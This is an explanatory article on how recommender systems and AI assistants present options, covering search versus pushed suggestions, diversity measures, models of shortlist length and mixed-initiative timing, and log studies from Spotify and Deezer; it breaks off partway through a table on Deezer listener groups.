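# Browsing for yourself or being shown suggestions: how AI assistants should present options

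## The two modes: browsing for yourself and being shown suggestions

Streaming services, online shops and AI assistants offer far more options than anyone can compare. There are two basic ways to narrow them down. In user-navigated exploration, people search, filter or browse, and decide for themselves where to look next. In a system-pushed suggestion, the software selects an option and shows it to someone who didn't specifically ask for it.

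Most products mix the two modes. Netflix has a search bar, but subscribers first see a homepage of titles that its software has picked for them. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) attribute about 80% of the nearly 97 billion hours that people watched in the first half of 2026 to such recommendations. The percentage comes from a 2015 paper, so it is a rough figure. An AI assistant can work in either mode, and some can also make the choice themselves. An agentic assistant is one that can carry out steps such as searching, booking or buying for its user.

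### One hotel, four ways

Suppose a traveller needs a hotel in Lisbon for three nights in May. She wants one on a quiet street for under €150 a night.

On a booking site she enters the city and the dates and gets, say, 600 hotels. She sets the price filter, picks a district, sorts by guest rating and reads carefully about eight hotels before choosing one. Those eight are her shortlist, the few options a user actually sees and compares out of all that exist. She drew it up mostly by herself, though the site's designers decided which filters to offer (there may be none for street noise) and which hotels come first until she changes the order.

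A travel app with a personalised feed shows her hotels before she types anything. It picks places similar to those she looked at before, or places that similar customers booked. She still makes the final choice, but the software makes the shortlist, and it takes her wish for a quiet street into account only if her past behaviour happened to reveal it.

In a chat, she can describe everything she wants, including her concern about street noise, and the assistant replies with three hotels and a line about each. This mixes the two modes, because she asked for hotels but not for those three, and she can't see the other 597. If she answers "something nearer the river", she is navigating again to a small extent.

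She could also give an agentic assistant the same description, with permission to pay, and receive a confirmation email. This is delegation, in which the assistant makes the choice as well as preparing it. The assistant may make a shortlist, but she never sees it.

| Way of finding the hotel | Who selects the shortlist | Who makes the choice | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and filters | Mostly the user | The user | Criteria, time |
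| Personalised feed | The system | The user | Past behaviour |
| Chat with three options | The system, from the user's description | The user | A description |
| Agent that books | The system | The system | A description and permission |

Whoever selects the shortlist limits the user's choice, because someone choosing among three hotels cannot choose a fourth. This makes steering possible, which means shaping what is shown, or how it is described, so that the user tends to pick what the system or its sponsor prefers. Steering can happen in any row of the table, since even a booking site can put paying hotels at the top of its list, but it is easier to notice in some rows than in others. On the booking site the traveller can re-sort the list, whereas in the chat she would have to ask for more options or look elsewhere. If she is given only a finished booking, she has nothing to compare it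 with.

### Why clicks stand in for satisfaction

A recommender system selects what appears in the feed by predicting what a user will like or click and ranking items accordingly. Konomi's June 2026 overview, *Enabling Intelligent User Control in AI-Driven Recommender Systems*, describes the traditional methods. Content-based systems match the attributes of items to a profile of the user, so a person who books small hotels sees more small hotels. Collaborative filtering uses patterns among similar users or items. It can recommend a hotel because people with similar bookings chose it, without any information about the hotel. Hybrid systems combine the two, and newer ones use deep learning and large language models. Konomi notes that collaborative filtering and the AI-driven methods are among the most powerful and also the hardest for users to understand or correct.

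"Like or click" covers two different things. Companies can't observe liking directly, but they can easily record clicks, purchases and minutes watched in enormous numbers, so engineers build systems to predict those. The social network X has been unusually open about how its system works. It released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. X says that a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and that a weighted combination of those predictions gives the post its score. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) says the underlying assumption is that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value. It calls this assumption imperfect because clicks and views disproportionately record fast, reactive responses.

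*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that the proxy can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. The paper compares the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host takes this for enthusiasm and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would move it. In the model, each person has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person goes straight on to the next one. The reflective side decides whether to continue only when the item has no such pull. After each item, there is also some chance that the reflective side will gain nothing from any more items. A person who has reached that point still goes through *p*/(1 − *p*) more items on average, where *p* is the probability that an item appeals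 to the impulsive side.

As a made-up example, suppose a user's reflective side wants five videos on average and values each at 2, while every video takes time worth 1 to her elsewhere. With *p* at one half, the average session runs to six videos. She gains 1 from each of the five she wants and loses 1 on the extra one, for a net value of 5 − 1 = 4. With *p* at 0.9, the average session would run to fourteen videos, with a net value of 5 − 9 = −4. Engagement has more than doubled, and she is worse off than if she had never opened the app. If she can foresee this, she stops opening it, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly quit. Engagement can still be a useful measure, since longer sessions in the model do mean happier users when impulse plays no part, but session length alone doesn't show whether impulse played a part.

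An obvious remedy is to ask people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that appears between videos and asks how well the last one matched the viewer's interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules marked as a match, only 48.3% were a match according to viewers' answers. For a model trained on the survey answers, the figure was 63.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also describes questionnaire answers as a more accurate guide to satisfaction than behaviour, though scarcer. Because answers are scarce, surveys have been used to correct click-based systems rather than replace them. At Meta, the survey model's score is one more input to the existing ranking.

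### Filtering by attributes, and "like this, but cheaper"

The traveller's filters come from a separate tradition called faceted browsing, in which users narrow a collection, in any order, by labels from several independent sets, or facets. In *Faceted Metadata for Image Search and Browsing* (2003), Yee, Swearingen and colleagues built a faceted interface to 35,000 images from a San Francisco art museum, with labels for artist, medium, date, place and theme. A user might choose bridges, then Europe, and find the pictures sorted into France, Italy and so on. Each link showed how many images it led to, and the designers left out links that led to none.

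Thirty-two art history students tried this faceted interface and a keyword search modelled largely on Google's image search. About 90% preferred the facets overall, even though that version was often some ten times slower. When the task was to find all the woodcuts made in the United States, 77% of the students using facets found the full set, compared with 21% of those using keywords, partly because keyword users did not try both the singular and the plural of a word. For simple tasks such as finding pictures of roses, the students' preferences split almost evenly. Facets were most useful when a search combined several criteria. Someone also had to label the collection first, and about a quarter of the students remarked on a confusing or misfiled label.

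Critiquing requires less of the user, who looks at one item and points out what is wrong with it. *The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999) gives the example of a man who enjoyed a bottle of Pinot Noir and asks an online wine catalogue for something similar. The top result costs $45, so he clicks a button marked "Less $$". He buys the next suggestion, another highly rated Pinot Noir for $10 less, without ever having to describe what he liked about the first bottle.

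The software discards every wine that isn't cheaper and sorts the rest by their similarity to the current bottle, one criterion at a time, starting with the type of wine, then price, quality, flavour and so on. In Entree, a restaurant guide built on the same method and online since 1996, cuisine came first. The designers chose these orderings based on what they thought mattered to buyers, so the user sets the direction but the designers' priorities determine which options appear. *The FindMe Approach to Assisted Browsing*, an earlier paper on the same family of programs, compares them to tour guides and gives them a second purpose, helping users understand how the range of options is laid out. A chat assistant that responds to "like this, but cheaper" is doing critiquing in ordinary language, though its users may not learn anything about the range.

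### Shneiderman, Maes and the paperclip

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) publicly debated whether people should operate software themselves or hand tasks over to it. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. His main example was FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to narrow the set, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left.

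Shneiderman's case rested partly on discovery. A similar display of 4,700 juvenile justice cases in Maryland showed odd lines of dots. The lines, which his team took for a bug, were groups of young people whom the police had brought in on the same day in drug busts. It is hard to see how anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that. He also argued that people who see the possibilities and act on them can take responsibility for the result.

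Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted software agents that learn a user's habits and keep working while the user does something else. Her agents were also proactive, meaning that they spoke or acted before anyone asked them to. One of them, Firefly, recommended films its users had not asked about. Another, Kasbah, haggled on behalf of people selling second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months. Maes thought the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen. She also thought people would still want to delegate tasks if they had a perfect interface. She said she would leave engine repairs to a mechanic even if her car had a perfect interface for doing them.

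Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights regions of the display that might interest the user. That would be a mixed-initiative design, in which either the user or the system can take the next step. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table" so long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to his focus on trained professionals with orderly data and hers on casual web users. She had also kept to tasks in which an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. That limit excludes errors like booking a non-refundable room in the wrong part of Lisbon. Neither presented a test of both approaches on the same task, though Shneiderman closed by calling for controlled studies.

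The best-known proactive assistant of the period did the agents' side no favours. Microsoft's Office 97 came with an animated helper, by default a paperclip that everyone came to call Clippy, which popped up when it detected a familiar task and offered, most notoriously, to help write a letter. Many users found it maddening. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and later dropped it. Shneiderman and Maes had already agreed that an agent needs no cartoon character, and Shneiderman cited Microsoft Bob, an earlier product with a "social" interface, as a failure. Still, Clippy was a poor test of what Maes proposed. It had the initiative without much of the personal knowledge that was supposed to justify it, and it kept offering help to people who had refused it many times. (Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, proposed a rule in 1999 for deciding when an interruption is worth its cost.)

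### Having control and feeling in control

Maes wanted a design in which the user "feels in control or has control when he or she wants it". A user can have one without the other. Autonomy is choosing for one's own reasons, with real alternatives and a fair view of them. Perceived control is how far users feel in charge. If all three hotels in the traveller's chat belong to a chain that pays the assistant's maker, and nobody tells her, she may feel entirely in charge while she lacks a fair view of the alternatives. A Kasbah seller takes no part in the haggling and may feel like a bystander, yet the agent works within a price and a deadline that he set for his own reasons.

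Surveys mostly measure how much control people feel they have. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users which features of the video app made them feel more or less in control. Recommendations and autoplay, which automatically starts the next video, mainly undermined their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. In 13 design sessions, people preferred interfaces that gave them more control when they came to YouTube with a specific intention. This is good evidence about perceived control, but it doesn't show whether search gave users a fairer view of the available videos. Testing that would require comparing what they saw with what they could have seen.

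### Wanting something else without knowing what

People without a specific intention may still want something different, even if they cannot say what. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) call this vague intent, a state between idle browsing and a definite request. They interviewed 12 young adults who used the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu or Douyin every day. All 12 said their feeds grew repetitive, and nine described wanting a change they could not put into words. "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of," one said. Most kept scrolling or switched to another app. Four tried the search box and gave up. One who marked posts as "not interested" got more from the same category.

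A sample of twelve heavy users, recruited by two researchers with Xiaohongshu addresses, can't show how common this state is. Even so, it is easy to see why both tools fail. A feed works from past behaviour, which the user has tired of, and search needs a query, which the user doesn't have. Critiquing helps only a little, because the wine buyer started with a bottle he liked and a definite complaint about its price, and this user has no such starting point.

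Xie and Qi conclude that the system should start the interaction, and they built an interface, RED-REC, that comments on the user's feed and offers a few directions to click. The museum study by Yee and colleagues suggests a less intrusive option, an opening page that lists the facets and their main categories without predicting the user's tastes. More than half of the students in the experiment remarked on this page, noting that it gave them "ideas about what to search for".

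## How diversity is measured and what simple models predict

Researchers need a measure of variety to check whether a feed has grown repetitive, as Xie and Qi's interviewees complained, or to compare it with a search box. They use several measures, which don't always agree. A few simple models also predict how recommendations affect variety, how long a shortlist should be and when an assistant should act without being asked. Most are small enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see what each result depends on.

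### Variety in one person's choices

The simplest measures need only the share of a person's choices that falls into each category. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, weights the logarithm of one over each share by the share itself and adds up the results:

*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*)

Suppose a user watches 60% comedies, 30% thrillers and 10% documentaries. The three entropy terms are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33, so the entropy is about 1.30 bits. An even split over three genres would give the maximum, about 1.58 bits. If an agentic assistant chooses her film each evening and always picks the likeliest genre, she gets a comedy every time and the entropy falls to 0. Comedy is the best guess on any single evening, so the loss of variety shows up only over many evenings.

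Entropy takes no account of how alike the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often gets the same entropy as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They use a generalist-specialist score instead. Spotify's software represents each song as a vector, a list of 40 numbers, which it learns from more than 850 million playlists. Songs that people often put in the same playlist end up pointing in similar directions. The score takes the average of a listener's songs, weighted by plays, and measures how closely each song points the same way as that average:

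*μ* = Σ *wⱼsⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

GS = Σ *wⱼ* cos(*sⱼ*, *μ*) / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *sⱼ* is the vector of song *j*, *wⱼ* is its number of plays, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A listener with two identical songs scores 1. If a listener plays two songs equally often, and their vectors are equally long and at right angles, the average is at 45 degrees to each, so the score is cos 45°, or 0.71. If one of those songs gets 90% of the plays, the score is 0.91. A high score means a narrow listener, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to entropy.

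Anderson and colleagues found that the score correlated at −0.77 with entropy over genres and −0.60 with another common measure, the Gini coefficient. They infer that either alternative would have led to similar conclusions. That is plausible for averages over millions of listeners, but with a correlation of −0.60, the measures can still differ considerably for one person. The score also depends on the map of songs, which records which songs people file together rather than how the songs sound.

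The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of inequality in wealth. For sales, line up the products from the least to the most popular and let *L*(*u*) be the share of sales that comes from the bottom fraction *u*. Then

*G* = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ *L*(*u*) d*u*

If four hotels each take a quarter of the bookings, the Gini coefficient *G* is 0. If one takes 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.45. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.25 in the even case and 0.52 in the uneven one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, reports both measures because the HHI summarises how broad the set of watched titles is, while the Gini coefficient measures how evenly viewing is spread within that set.

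Two Gini coefficients are comparable only if both count unsold items in the same way. Suppose a site lists two hotels that sell equally well, so *G* is 0. If the site then adds 98 hotels that nobody books, *G* rises to 0.98, even though guests book the same hotels as before. The HHI stays at 0.5.

### One person's variety and everyone's

Individual diversity is how varied one person's choices are. Aggregate diversity is how varied the choices of a whole population are, taken together. Either can rise while the other falls, as three invented viewers show:

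| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Half comedies, half thrillers | Comedies only |
| Ben | Half comedies, half thrillers | Thrillers only |
| Chloe | Half comedies, half thrillers | Documentaries only |
| Entropy for each person | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Entropy for all three together | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

Each viewer now watches a narrower range, but the three together watch a wider one. If they had instead started as specialists and ended up sharing the same two interests, each would watch a wider range while the group's range shrank. Whether recommendations "reduce diversity" in a given dataset can therefore depend on whether diversity is measured for each person or across the group.

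*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) defines the filter-bubble effect as the diversity between users divided by the diversity within each user's choices. In the table, this ratio starts at 0 because the three viewers are identical, then grows without limit as the variety in each viewer's choices falls to zero. Homogenisation is strongest when both kinds of diversity are low and everyone watches the same few things.

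### Why recommenders tend to favour what already sells

Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a small model to show why recommenders can lead customers towards the hits, although many people expected them to favour obscure products. Similar customers arrive one after another, and each buys one of two products, such as a night at hotel A or hotel B. Without a recommendation, each would pick A with probability *p*. The site recommends whichever hotel has sold more, and a customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. The next customer therefore books A with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* while A leads, and *p*(1 − *r*) while B leads.

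With *p* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35, so whichever hotel is ahead tends to stay ahead. In the long run, A ends up with 85% of bookings in about 73% of cases and 35% in the other 27%. In those 27%, the hotel that fewer customers prefer gets most of the bookings because a few early guests happened to book it. On average, A's share ends up about 30 percentage points from an even split, compared with 20 without recommendations. Fleder and Hosanagar found that concentration rises for most combinations of *p* and *r*.

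They then simulated something closer to a real shop, with 50 customers and 50 products scattered over a map. Customers prefer products near them but know only some of those on sale. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. With a standard collaborative filter, the average Gini coefficient rose from 0.72 to 0.81. A filter that gives less weight to popular products, which industry experts described as common practice, still raised it to 0.74. With this second filter, the average customer bought 1.83 different products, about 0.15 more than before, but the products customers discovered were ones others had already bought.

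Whether a recommender raises or lowers concentration depends on what it replaces. If customers had previously used a list of the five best sellers to choose, the Gini coefficient started at 0.85 and both filters lowered it. The effect also depends on how strongly the recommender pushes a product. When it only informed customers, the filter with the markdown slightly reduced concentration, and people found products closer to their tastes. When the push was strong, they bought products further from their tastes because the recommended product was easier to click.

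Some of the assumptions matter a good deal. In the two-hotel model, customers follow advice equally often however well it suits them. In both models the catalogue is fixed and the software knows only what people bought, so a product without sales can hardly get its first recommendation. A content-based system can recommend a new hotel from its description, and so can a chat assistant. (If the assistant relies on the number of reviews, though, the same loop can start there.)

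Later simulations mostly agree that recommendations raise individual diversity but lower aggregate diversity. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, modelled users who drift towards similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations widened what each user consumed and made users more alike. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), each person's purchases became more varied as more of the simulated buying went through a recommender, with individual Gini coefficients falling by 11% to 35%. Nearly all of that gain went to medium and heavy buyers. Collective diversity fell for every algorithm but one, by as much as 28%.

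Recommenders seem to concentrate sales more in some markets than in others. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) ran such simulations on data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. The collective Gini coefficient generally rose with use of the recommender on the Amazon data, in one case from 0.71 to 0.95, but changed little on the Last.fm data. All of these results come from simulated customers, and the records of real ones, including Spotify's, are a separate kind of evidence.

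### How many options to look at

Fleder and Hosanagar's two filters recommend one product at a time. An assistant usually offers several, which raises the question of how many are worth reading about. Suppose each hotel's value to the Lisbon traveller is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she learns it only by reading the listing. The best of *n* hotels is then worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for one hotel, 0.75 for three and about 0.86 for six.

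The *n*th listing therefore adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). If reading each listing takes time and effort worth 0.02 to her, she should read six, because the sixth adds 0.024 and the seventh only 0.018. Her average net value is then 0.74.

She does better still if she can stop whenever she likes. Her best rule is then to take the first hotel worth at least 0.8, because at 0.8 one more listing would improve her result by 0.02 on average, exactly the amount deducted for reading it. She reads five listings on average and nets 0.80. A browsing user can follow this rule, while someone given a fixed shortlist has to read what is there or ask for more.

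Software can read listings with less effort than a traveller, so it should look at more of them. If reading each listing subtracts 0.0001 from the payoff, an agent should look at 99 hotels, and the best of them is worth 0.99 on average. This is a strong reason to let the agent do the reading, provided that it scores hotels as the traveller would. If its scores are unrelated to her tastes, its top choice out of 99 is worth 0.5 to her on average, the same as a hotel picked at random.

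The arithmetic also treats each hotel as an independent random draw from the same pool. Three near-identical hotels are worth little more than one, so a long shortlist can still give her little to choose from. A sorted list also breaks this assumption, because later options tend to be worse, and she should stop sooner than the arithmetic suggests. Finally, the arithmetic assumes that each listing takes the same effort to consider, which leaves out choice overload, the possibility that a long list makes people choose worse or feel worse about their choice.

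### What mix of options to show

Recommenders are usually trained for accuracy, which works against variety. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, imagined a Netflix user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If the recommender has no other information, an all-romance list will be right 70% of the time. Picking genres at random in proportion to the user's history will be right 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time. Adding data about individual films may not make the most accurate list more varied. In a large public set of film ratings, Steck found that the top title in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. This user favours romance by 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, so even the tenth romance is more likely to be played than the top action film, and the most accurate list of ten still contains no action films.

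Steck's remedy is calibration, which makes the mix of genres in the list match the mix in the user's history. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*C* = Σ *p*(*g*) log(*p*(*g*)/*q*(*g*))

where *p*(*g*) is the share of genre *g* in her history and *q*(*g*) its share in the list. (Steck blends 1% of *p* into *q*, so that an absent genre doesn't lead to division by zero.) For this user, and with natural logarithms, a list of ten with no action films gets a penalty of 1.13. With one action film it is 0.15, with two 0.03 and with three 0. Most of the penalty is for leaving a genre out altogether. The software then adds films one at a time, trying to make (1 − *λ*) × *predicted scores* − *λ* × *C* as large as possible. The designers choose *λ*, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for balance.

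A calibrated list can lack diversity. With two genres, the most diverse list would be half romance and half action, but a user who has watched only romances gets a calibrated list of only romances. Plain calibration never shows people anything outside their past interests, so Steck suggests blending in a small share of every genre. Plain calibration would also keep the same proportions for people who have tired of them.

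*Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), reviewed 53 papers on the method. Of these, 88% tested it only on stored data. The single field test found that calibrating for popularity could promote lesser-known items without reducing clicks. In a 500-person study, one of the few with human participants, researchers used calibration to favour low-budget films and less popular ones. This changed what people chose without making the list seem worse to them, and they reported noticing the change only when the system pointed it out. That is reassuring about quality, but it also means that a designer with other aims could steer people the same way.

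In *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) explain why accuracy and diversity conflict. Standard accuracy measures give credit for every good item on a list, although a person can watch only one film in an evening. If only the best item counts, a more varied list can score higher. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a traveller wants the old town and 30% sure that she wants the riverside. A hotel in the wrong area is worth nothing to her, and one in the right area is worth a random number between 0 and 1, as before. The best of three old-town hotels is worth 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525 on average. Replacing one of them with a riverside hotel raises the average to 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.617, because a third old-town hotel adds less than a first riverside one.

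The best amount of variety depends on how the values are spread. With the even spread used here, Peng and colleagues show that the shares on a long list should follow the square roots of the probabilities, which turns 70/30 into roughly 60/40. If values follow an exponential distribution, the best mix is exactly 70/30, so Steck's rule is a special case. If every item either satisfies or doesn't, with the same chance, each type should get equal space. If a few items are worth vastly more than the rest, the most likely type should get more than its proportional share.

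The types of item that are hardest to match to people's tastes should get the most space. Peng and colleagues use this to explain why a supermarket gives more room to ice cream than to milk, even though more people want milk. Shoppers will accept nearly any milk but are particular about ice cream.

Most of these results hold only as lists grow long. The square-root result has too large a margin of error to be useful for a list of three, so a short list needs a direct calculation like the hotel one. The main model also assumes that a user wants only one type of item at a time, so it doesn't cover a traveller who wants both a quiet street and a river view.

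### When to stay silent, ask or act

A good shortlist can still arrive at a bad moment. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule for deciding whether a system should act without a request. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help. There are four outcomes, since the user either wants it or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Let *B* be the benefit of acting instead of doing nothing when she wants help, and *H* the harm of acting instead of doing nothing when she doesn't. The expected gain from acting is

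*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

which is positive when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

So the threshold is the harm of unwanted help divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of wanted help. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so the units don't matter. If unwanted help does a harm of 3 and wanted help brings a benefit of 1, the system should act only when *p* is above 0.75. Booking a non-refundable room the user doesn't want might do a harm of 30. With the same benefit of 1, the threshold would be about 0.97.

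Horvitz adds the option of asking first. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action and brings somewhat less benefit than a wanted one. If the harm of asking is 0.5 and the benefit is 0.8, asking beats silence when *p* is above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38. Acting beats asking when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.8*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above about 0.93.

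| Probability that help is wanted | Gain from silence | Gain from asking | Gain from acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.24 | −2.20 | Stay silent |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.60 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 | Act |

If the system can only act or stay silent, its threshold for acting is 0.75. Being able to ask raises that threshold to 0.93, so the system no longer acts at 0.80.

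The thresholds depend on the situation. They rise when the user is deep in another task, because interrupting her does more harm, and fall when she is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm. Horvitz built the rule into Lookout, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each message the user opened and estimated whether she would want to schedule something. Its classifier had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, Lookout did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check. When it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week. Users could set the thresholds.

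Horvitz also measured how long several users read a message before they turned to the calendar, to set how long Lookout should wait. The paper does not report a trial of whether people were better off with the rule.

The rule depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. If a system estimates the probability at 0.95 when it is really 0.80, it will act and gain 0.20 on average, when asking would have gained 0.54. The rule also treats each decision separately, but the tenth unwanted question of the day probably annoys people more than the first. A designer who keeps the harm fixed could therefore build an assistant that interrupts too often, as Clippy did. *B* can also include benefits to the company, such as a commission, which lower the threshold and make the assistant interrupt more often.

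### An agent that misreads the menu

Horvitz's system was uncertain about what the user wanted to do. An agent can also misunderstand which options the user wants it to choose from. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) describe a person who asks an AI for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. The AI interprets "economics" more broadly than she does and recommends an article from a political science journal.

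In their model, the user has a menu *S*. The AI chooses from its own version of the menu, *I*(*S*), which can leave out options and include some that aren't on the menu, and picks the option it ranks highest. The user sees only the menu and the pick. The only requirement on the AI's version is monotonicity, which means that if a longer menu contains a shorter one, the AI's version of the longer menu contains its version of the shorter one.

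This is enough to infer part of the AI's ranking. Suppose the AI picks hotel B from a short list and hotel A from a longer list that includes the whole short one. It must have read B in the short list, because it picked B. By monotonicity, it also read B in the longer list. It picked A there, so it ranks A above B.

The paper's first main theorem is that a fixed ranking plus monotonic misreading can explain a set of picks exactly when such inferences never form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Even then, the picks may not reveal the whole ranking. The AI's ranking can differ from the user's even if every pick suits her, and the difference might become visible only when the AI's reading changes, for example after an update.

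A stricter condition, double monotonicity, reveals the whole ranking. It requires that the AI's reading of one menu contains its reading of another only when the first menu really contains the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that the only misreadings this allows are relabellings, in which the AI consistently takes one option for another. In their example, adapted here to hotels, the AI takes A for B, B for C and C for A. It ranks A above B and B above C, as the user does.

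| Menu | The AI's reading | Its pick | On the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | No |
| B | C | C | No |
| C | A | A | No |
| A, B | B, C | B | Yes |
| B, C | A, C | A | No |
| A, C | A, B | A | Yes |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A | Yes |

The AI has the user's ranking and applies it correctly, yet four of its seven picks aren't on the menu. When the menu is A and B, it picks B, although the user would have preferred A. This mistake is worse in a way, because B is on the menu and looks like an ordinary choice. The problem is immediately visible when a menu has only one option.

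To rule out relabelling, Kops and Tsakas add a condition that leaves only the correct reading. They prove that this case corresponds to a standard test of rational choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent that picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. The test as stated in the paper also needs to require that the pick is on the menu. Without that requirement, an AI that recommends hotel A whatever it is shown passes even on menus without A, because it never reverses itself.

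Real agents can easily break the model's assumptions. The model has no randomness, but a chat assistant may answer the same question differently on different days. Its menus have no order, so it can't represent a position effect, where an option is picked more or less often only because of its place in a list. Monotonicity also fails if an agent reads every entry in a list of three hotels but only the first page of a list of 600, because it can miss a hotel in the long list that it noticed in the short one. A complete test of the model also requires a pick from every possible menu, and even ten hotels make 1,023 menus.

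## What logs and field experiments on large platforms show

Simulated customers behave as their designers assume, but streaming services keep detailed records of what real customers do, including whether a person searched for a song or got it from a recommended playlist. These logs cover enormous numbers of people, but they only show what people did when they chose for themselves whether to search or use recommendations. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign users to different versions of a service, so a clear difference between large groups must come from the versions.

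### Searching and being served on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues calculated their generalist-specialist score for more than 100 million paying Spotify subscribers, using about 70 billion plays from the first 28 days of July 2019. A play counted as "organic" if the listener had searched for the song, kept it in a collection or opened another user's playlist. It counted as "programmed" if the song came from a personalised playlist, a playlist by Spotify's editors or a radio station generated from a starting song. Each subscriber got two scores, one for each kind of listening.

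For the vast majority of listeners, organic listening was more varied than programmed listening, though the paper charts the gap without giving an average. This is expected, since the software recommends songs similar to those a person already plays. But part of the gap may come from how the score works. A higher score means narrower listening, and the score tends to be higher when there are fewer songs to average. Two songs at right angles scored 0.71 in the earlier example, but four songs all at right angles to one another score only 0.5. Someone who plays 300 songs of her own choosing and a dozen recommended ones could look narrower in the programmed mode partly because it has fewer songs, and the paper describes no correction for this in its comparison.

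Changes over time fitted the same pattern. People whose listening broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 had moved towards their own playlists and away from every kind of programmed listening. Subscribers' scores were fairly stable over that year, with a correlation of 0.56 between the two months.

People with broad tastes were also more likely to subscribe and to stay subscribed. Among the least active subscribers, specialists left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, while generalists left at a rate 5 points above it. Among highly active subscribers, specialists were 3 points above that average and generalists 7 points below. On the free version, the most active extreme generalists later subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points for extreme specialists.

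If variety caused people to stay, a recommender that narrowed their listening would cost Spotify money in the long run. Anderson and colleagues raise this possibility but don't settle whether variety is the cause. Someone who loves music probably explores widely and keeps paying for it regardless of what the recommender does.

The same paper reports a one-week randomised test on 540,000 users of the free version who had opened playlists of hits from particular decades. The software ordered the songs either by popularity or by similarity to the listener's tastes. Ordering by similarity raised the number of songs played by 25.66% among specialists and 10.03% among generalists. Skips also rose, by 2.89% among specialists and 4.71% among generalists. Ordering by similarity thus worked better for people whose tastes were already narrow. The test doesn't show how either group would have fared by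 searching, because the software ordered every listener's playlist.

### Repeat listening on Deezer

Results differed at Deezer, a French rival of Spotify. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) tracked 8,639 paying subscribers in France through 2019. It separated algorithmic recommendations from playlists made by Deezer's staff, two sources that the Spotify study had counted together, and sorted listeners into four groups by how they reached their songs.

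| Group | Share of listeners | Plays a typical member chose herself | Plays from algorithms | Plays from editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very organic | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Organic | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Algorithmic | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Editorial | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% |

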